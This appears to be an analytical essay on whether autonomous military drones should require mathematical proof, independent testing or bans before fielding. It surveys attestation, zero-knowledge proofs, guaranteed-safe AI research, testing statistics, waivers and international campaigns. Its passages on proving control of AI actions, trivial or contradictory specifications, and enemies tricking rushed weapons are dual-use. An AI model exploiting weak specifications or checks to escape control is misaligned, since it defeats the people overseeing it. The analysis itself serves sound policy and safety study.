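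Hardware attestation is fast enough for ordinary use, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. Nvidia says the protections on its H100 AI processor do not cover "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Such attacks are a greater risk for drones than for processors in a guarded data center, because a military has to expect the enemy to take captured drones apart in a laboratory.

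The only reported military trial appears to be from November 2025. Lagrange Labs' press release *Lagrange Demonstrates Verifiable AI Autonomy in Anduril Lattice SDK Environment* describes a reconnaissance system that assessed threats, chose a response and calculated movements. The company's DeepProve software generated a proof for each decision. The press release calls this a "production demonstration", but Lagrange later described it as a prototype in its review of the year. That review lists the calculations as proximity detection, tactical classification and movement, which may be much simpler than recognizing vehicles in camera images.

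The press release gives no proving times for these decisions, and there appears to be no independent confirmation of the results. It also claims the proofs give commanders "mathematical certainty of correct behavior", which is more than they can provide. Such a proof can show that the authorized model processed certain data, but it would still be valid if the data were false or the model misclassified a tractor as a tank. Defense and Munitions reports that Raytheon, which makes the Patriot system, has registered Lagrange as an approved supplier. Registration allows the company to sell to Raytheon but isn't evidence that any weapon uses its software. No public account describes a zero-knowledge proof generated on an armed weapon.

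## The arguments over making proof a condition of fielding

Neither the US directive nor the Coons–Reed bill makes mathematical proof a condition of fielding a weapon. There is a case for compulsory proof of a weapon's most dangerous functions, but many critics of the present rules would accept better testing instead. The Pentagon wants fewer obstacles to fielding, and campaigners reject autonomous attacks on people whatever the evidence.

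### The case for compulsory proof

The general case for proof comes from research on AI safety. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, only if they build it to provably satisfy requirements they specify. They want extremely high confidence that the world is safe, not just for it to turn out that way. Since computation harms nobody until it leads to an action, they would put precise "guardrails" around actions. Even an AI whose reasoning nobody understands would have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

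*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a family of approaches that each need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification, to the extent that the world model is accurate. The paper argues that developers should have to demonstrate safety once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability, and points out that critical infrastructure and other safety-critical systems already have to meet high standards.

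Both papers discuss AI in general, so neither can be read as endorsing a rule that weapons must be proven safe before they are fielded. It is hard to find any researcher or organization that publicly demands such a rule. The case for one is still worth setting out, because much of the papers' reasoning applies to a large drone fleet.

Under the rule, nobody could field the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 identical drones until the developer had proved that a drone never starts an attack outside its area, after its 30 minutes, without a valid authorization or after an abort. Engineers can state these properties exactly. A fault that violates any of them could affect every drone at once, and ordinary trials are bad at finding such faults. The proof costs the same for 10,000 drones as for ten, and the HACMS helicopter showed that proven software can work on a real military aircraft.

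### How much of it applies to weapons

Critics doubt that anyone can prove an advanced AI safe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a proof about the real world depends on current physics and may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He suspects that only a fictitious system needing an infeasible amount of computing power could be proved safe. Another researcher in the same paper thinks that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible.

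The proof about weapon release was useless once the processor could restart. This is a more mundane version of Goertzel's objection about new physics, which won't affect a drone's timer. Engineers have proved useful properties of the small neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, so the objection that networks are too complex to verify is too sweeping. It is more plausible for the network that processes a drone's camera images, which also lacks a specification to prove.

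To prove that a drone will stay inside its permitted area, engineers need a world model made of a few equations for speed, braking and wind, and a specification that is a line on a map. For the rule "attack only military vehicles", they have neither a specification nor a world model that covers tractors under tarpaulins. Requiring a proof for each action runs into the same problem. Before an attack, the drone could show that its recorded position, time and authorization satisfy the rules, but it couldn't prove that the object in front of it is a tank.

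The rule that developers must show their systems are safe carries over easily from other safety-critical systems to autonomous weapons. The comparison gives less support to compulsory proof, because civil aviation lets developers replace some tests with proofs but doesn't require a proof at any level.

### Better tests and independent reviewers

Others see rigorous testing as the main requirement, and some see it as a moral duty. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article by scholars at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, starts from the view that a state may keep an army to protect people from violent attack. The state must prepare for war in ways that minimize the risk of starting an unjust war or fighting unjustly. Weapons that use AI tend to fail in circumstances their developers didn't plan for, and operators may not understand why. Fielding them without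 rigorous testing and a legal review therefore increases both risks and violates that duty.

The article applies this duty to any weapon that uses AI in targeting, even if a person makes the final decision. It recommends starting with few unsupervised tasks and adding more as the evidence improves, much as hospitals give junior doctors more responsibility over time. Tests would continue throughout the weapon's life, and testers would repeat some of them in each new environment.

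But the article concedes that the range of situations to test is "immense, if not infinite". Militaries may have to accept some risk of failure, give up on quantifying it precisely and make sure weapons fail harmlessly. That is realistic, but developers still wouldn't know how many trials are enough.

More concretely, Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, want Congress to fund independent testing of military AI at universities and federally funded research centers, with part of the work done outside the Pentagon. The testers would compare the software's target recognition with that of human analysts on classified data, try to deceive the software, and repeat the tests for every new version. Kane and Chaudhry call for independent testing rather than proof, even though Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. They write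 mainly about language models that help choose targets, and such models are much harder to specify than a drone's timer.

Approving software as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and by then developers may have replaced the version under review. To speed this up, Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional approval the default. They would keep the separate test of whether the software does what its vendor claims.

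Several former officials also favor better testing. In a 2025 War on the Rocks article, the last two directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office called for renewed investment in testing that combines new tools with human expertise. They know the work well but are hardly neutral about their old office. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares fielding untested decision software with fielding a fighter jet that nobody has test-flown.

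The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wants Congress to act through the fiscal 2027 defense act. Its October 2026 article, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, calls for robust guardrails to ensure that the Pentagon upholds safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops AI-enabled capabilities.

A law still needs people to carry it out. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the fiscal 2026 defense act authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI. The deadlines for all three have passed, and the Pentagon had established none of them by August.

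### Looser rules for speed

The Trump administration argues that the military adopts new technology too slowly. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as Kane and Chaudhry describe it, created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from a statute. The strategy also requires the military to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. President Trump's June memorandum then called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It made assurance one of its four pillars but did not assign the work to any office or provide money for it.

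*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a similar effort for weapons that shoot down drones, which have historically needed lengthy approvals. Vincent reports that Hegseth compares cheap drones to the longbows an outnumbered English army used to defeat French knights at Agincourt in 1415. The revised targeting doctrine cites speed and rivals' progress in AI as possible reasons for full autonomy. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to NDTV, doesn't introduce any.

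The best argument for speed is that an approval process suited to a fighter jet is too slow for a cheap drone. A procedure that takes two years may approve a drone that the enemy learned to jam 18 months earlier. Troops who try imperfect drones, report what goes wrong and get new software within weeks may end up with better weapons than troops who wait.

Ukraine's experience supports part of this argument. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026, Carnegie Endowment) reports that Ukraine cut testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." But Steckler limits the lesson to cheap, semi-autonomous systems that people operate. Nobody watches the hypothetical fleet after launch, so it has no pilot to notice a malfunction.

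Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists testing as one of eight barriers to military AI, alongside problems such as bureaucracy and weak industry. He wants the Pentagon to modernize testing rather than eliminate it, because cutting it could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using the weapons. In his examples, testing also looks less like the main cause of delay. The Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, first flew a year after its 2012 contract but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019. Development continued throughout that time, and accidents still grounded the fleet for months in 2020. The THAAD missile defense system took 16 years from contract to fielding, and its manufacturer blamed the early test failures on rushed development and poor quality control.

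Ukraine tests for only two weeks, yet it still doesn't have large numbers of fully autonomous drones. Steckler reports that human pilots still outperform the available software, so Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. He also reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. If he is right, relaxing the rules would mostly get weaker software into the field sooner.

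### No autonomous attacks on people

Better evidence wouldn't satisfy some opponents of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of roughly 270 organizations, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

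Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists concerns such as unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. Better software could reduce the first two. The deeper objection is that a person should not die because sensor data matched a profile, without anyone having decided about that person. Neither a lower error rate nor a proof answers this objection, because even when the match is correct, no human has made that decision.

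A further, practical objection is that whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing and intend to do. A soldier trying to surrender may look much like one reaching for a weapon.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that artillery already kills people whom nobody has individually chosen. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the shelling it replaced, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a serious argument against an absolute rule, but it needs evidence from conditions like those of the war in which the weapon would be used.

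The ban on targeting people would also not cover much of the planned fleet. The hypothetical drones attack vehicles, which the ban might permit even though the crews inside would die. Reviewers would therefore still need evidence about everything the drones could mistake for a military vehicle.

The ICRC, quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), counts 163 states behind an October resolution calling for talks on an instrument, though not all of them necessarily want this particular ban. Because the convention's consensus rule lets any member block an agreement, some observers and former military officials say states should be prepared to consider a separate process, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

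### What a delay costs

The claim that delaying deployment causes deaths is true only in some wars. Suppose testers can fly 100 drone sorties a day and need a month to fly 2,995. If the month's work reduces the fleet's failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it prevents about 90 unintended engagements in 10,000 sorties. If 200 troops at the front would die that month without the drones, fielding them early may be defensible. If the drones would sit in a warehouse, the delay causes no deaths directly.

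In peacetime, the argument against requiring proof before fielding has to be about deterrence, since an enemy may attack before the weapons are ready. But an enemy is more likely to fear drones that have worked in demanding trials than a large stock of untested ones.

Checking also delays fielding only if everything else is ready first. Engineers can write a proof while the factory is still being built. Steckler blames the poor output of Replicator, the earlier drone program, partly on weak American industry, which a shorter test plan won't fix. He cites one drone manufacturer's claim that building drones in the United States is about 100 times more expensive because the country restricts Chinese components in weapons.

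American rules don't always prevent fast fielding, either. The LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, went from a contract in summer 2025 to combat in less than a year. The directive was in force throughout, though it is unclear whether the LUCAS needed the senior review.

### Whether rivals would follow

Russia has already used drones that choose their own targets, and nobody expects it to hold back while the United States proves its own weapons reliable. This is a good argument against a treaty that binds only the states willing to keep it. It is a weaker argument against a national reliability rule, because a rival that skips testing may get drones that hit the wrong things. The rule would put a country at a disadvantage if the checks took long enough to delay good weapons.

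*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* explains why states may still rush to field these weapons. In a security dilemma, one state's military investment makes others feel less safe, so they invest too. AI intensifies the dilemma because other states can't see a weapon's software and may assume the worst. They may also believe that whoever strikes first at machine speed will win. Each side might then field weapons it would rather have tested for longer.

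The article suggests that governments avoid talk of an "AI arms race", publicly commit to testing, and disclose how they test without revealing the results for particular weapons. Governments could also share methods for shutting a weapon down safely, though this might make an adversary's weapons more effective. These measures are easy to adopt, but a promise to test is hard for outsiders to check, for the same reason that the software is hard to check.

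Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch rejects the argument that "if we don't build it, they will". In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she says the United States is ignoring its ability to set international norms and cites the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which went ahead despite objections from major military powers. These treaties are an encouraging precedent, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

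### Weapons that endanger their own side

Unreliable weapons are a military problem as well as a humanitarian one. In a June 12 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned Hegseth that weakening the directive's safeguards could lead to more friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The United States could also lose its bases in an allied country, or its right to fly over it, after an accident there. An enemy might therefore trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

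Past shortcuts support the warning. Steckler cites the M-16 rifle, which the military rushed to Vietnam, where it often failed, and untested body armor that the Army issued in the early 2000s. Soldiers may also refuse weapons they don't trust. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of a US warship postponed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

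Anthropic also raised reliability in its dispute with the Pentagon, arguing in February 2026 that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. The Pentagon argued mainly about authority, since it wanted vendors to permit any lawful use. It later told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which addresses how it uses the models now but doesn't show that they could work unsupervised. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in letting a company decide which uses to permit, but they think the Pentagon's weak assurance undermines its claim that it alone should decide.

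These arguments support requiring good evidence, but they leave open whether it should be a proof. A proof that the drones stop attacking before friendly infantry arrive would rule out one kind of friendly fire, but the drones could still mistake an allied truck for an enemy one before they stop.

### Compared with soldiers and older weapons

People also make terrible mistakes in war, so it seems unfair to demand perfection from a drone. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would require that error rates not exceed documented human ones, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). The summary warns that this is hard to validate, and that a high or poorly defined human rate could let risky systems pass.

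Kane and Chaudhry report that as of 2024 Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations. The software may match the analysts by now, but no newer figures are public.

Measuring a difference between low error rates takes more testing. Suppose human pilots wrongly attack 2% of the civilian vehicles they see and the software 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would have to show about 2,300 civilian vehicles to the pilots and as many to the software. The pilots would also need to be as tired and hurried as in combat, or the test would understate their error rate.

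Pilots and autonomous weapons with the same average error rate can also pose different risks. If 500 pilots each misjudge one civilian vehicle in 100, they will probably misjudge different ones, while a single program running on 10,000 drones may misjudge the same kind of van every time.

Whether an autonomous weapon is judged safe enough can depend on what it is compared with. A drone that wrongly attacks 1% of civilian vehicles may be much safer than an artillery barrage across the same area, but more dangerous than a pilot with a good camera. If the commander would otherwise not have attacked at all, every civilian the drones kill is an additional death. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends comparing each weapon with the available alternatives for the same task and environment, which would at least require the weapon's supporters to name those alternatives.

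### Proofs of very little

Requiring a proof gives developers a reason to choose a property that is easy to prove. For example, a developer might be able to prove in an afternoon that a drone never attacks unless its software reports a target, but that would be true even if the software reported every tractor as a target.

Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A proof shows that if assumptions A hold, then property P holds, and this statement is true for any P when A can never hold. If the engineers assume both that the processor never restarts and that every mission begins with a restart, they can prove any property of the drone.

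Reviewers can catch many flaws in the specification behind a proof. They can ask for a possible mission that satisfies all the assumptions and ends in an attack. If none exists, either the assumptions contradict each other or the drone is safe only because it never fires. Reviewers can also plant faults in copies of the software, for instance by deleting the record of an abort. If the proof still holds, the specification is too weak. It would help most if someone other than the developer wrote the specification.

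Like a proof, a test can be trivial, since a developer can choose an easy test range. The word "proof" may still impress officials more than "2,995 clean flights at one range", so a trivial proof could do more harm than a trivial test.

### Waivers and exemptions

A strict proof rule accomplishes little if officials can set it aside whenever it is inconvenient. The directive already allows waivers and exemptions, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't in a statute. If the proof rule were only Pentagon policy, officials could therefore waive it without a vote in Congress.

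A statute can have exceptions too. Slotkin's bill would let the secretary of defense waive its restrictions for up to a year and renew the waiver. The developer could replace the software many times under a single waiver. The bill would require notice within five days, but much of the detail could be in a classified annex.

A rule with no waiver would be hard to defend if an ally were under attack and only a signature was missing. A narrower waiver could cover a fixed number of weapons in one theater and end after 90 days. To renew it, the Pentagon would have to show what it learned from the first period of use. Officials could still waive the rule often, but each decision would leave a record.

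### Requirements that could be written

A government can set different requirements for different functions, requiring proof for some but not others. The table shows what these requirements might look like for the invented fleet. The times are rough estimates, and much of the work could be done in parallel.

| Function covered | Evidence demanded | Who checks | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit, area limit, authorization and abort | Proof under listed assumptions, including restarts, plus tests on the real hardware | An independent team that reruns the proof and plants faults | Months at first, days after a small change |
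| Separation of the camera software from the release software | A verified kernel or equivalent, and an attack by a red team | Red team that doesn't work for the developer | About six weeks |
| Target recognition | Error rates for each protected class in stated conditions, from secret images and live sorties | Testing office or outside laboratory | About a month for 2,995 sorties, days to replay images after an update |
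| Choice of autonomy over a human operator | Both perform the same task in the same conditions | Outside laboratory | Weeks |
| Behavior of the whole fleet | Trials on many days and in many landscapes, then fielding in small steps with failure reports | Testing office and commander | Months, partly during use |
| Identity of the software on each drone | Signed software and attestation before launch | Launch crew | Seconds to minutes per drone |
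| Waiver of any of these | Written reason, limit on numbers, 90-day expiry | Congressional defense committees | Days |
| Attacks aimed at people, if banned | None accepted | Legal reviewer | Not applicable, because nobody may field the weapon |
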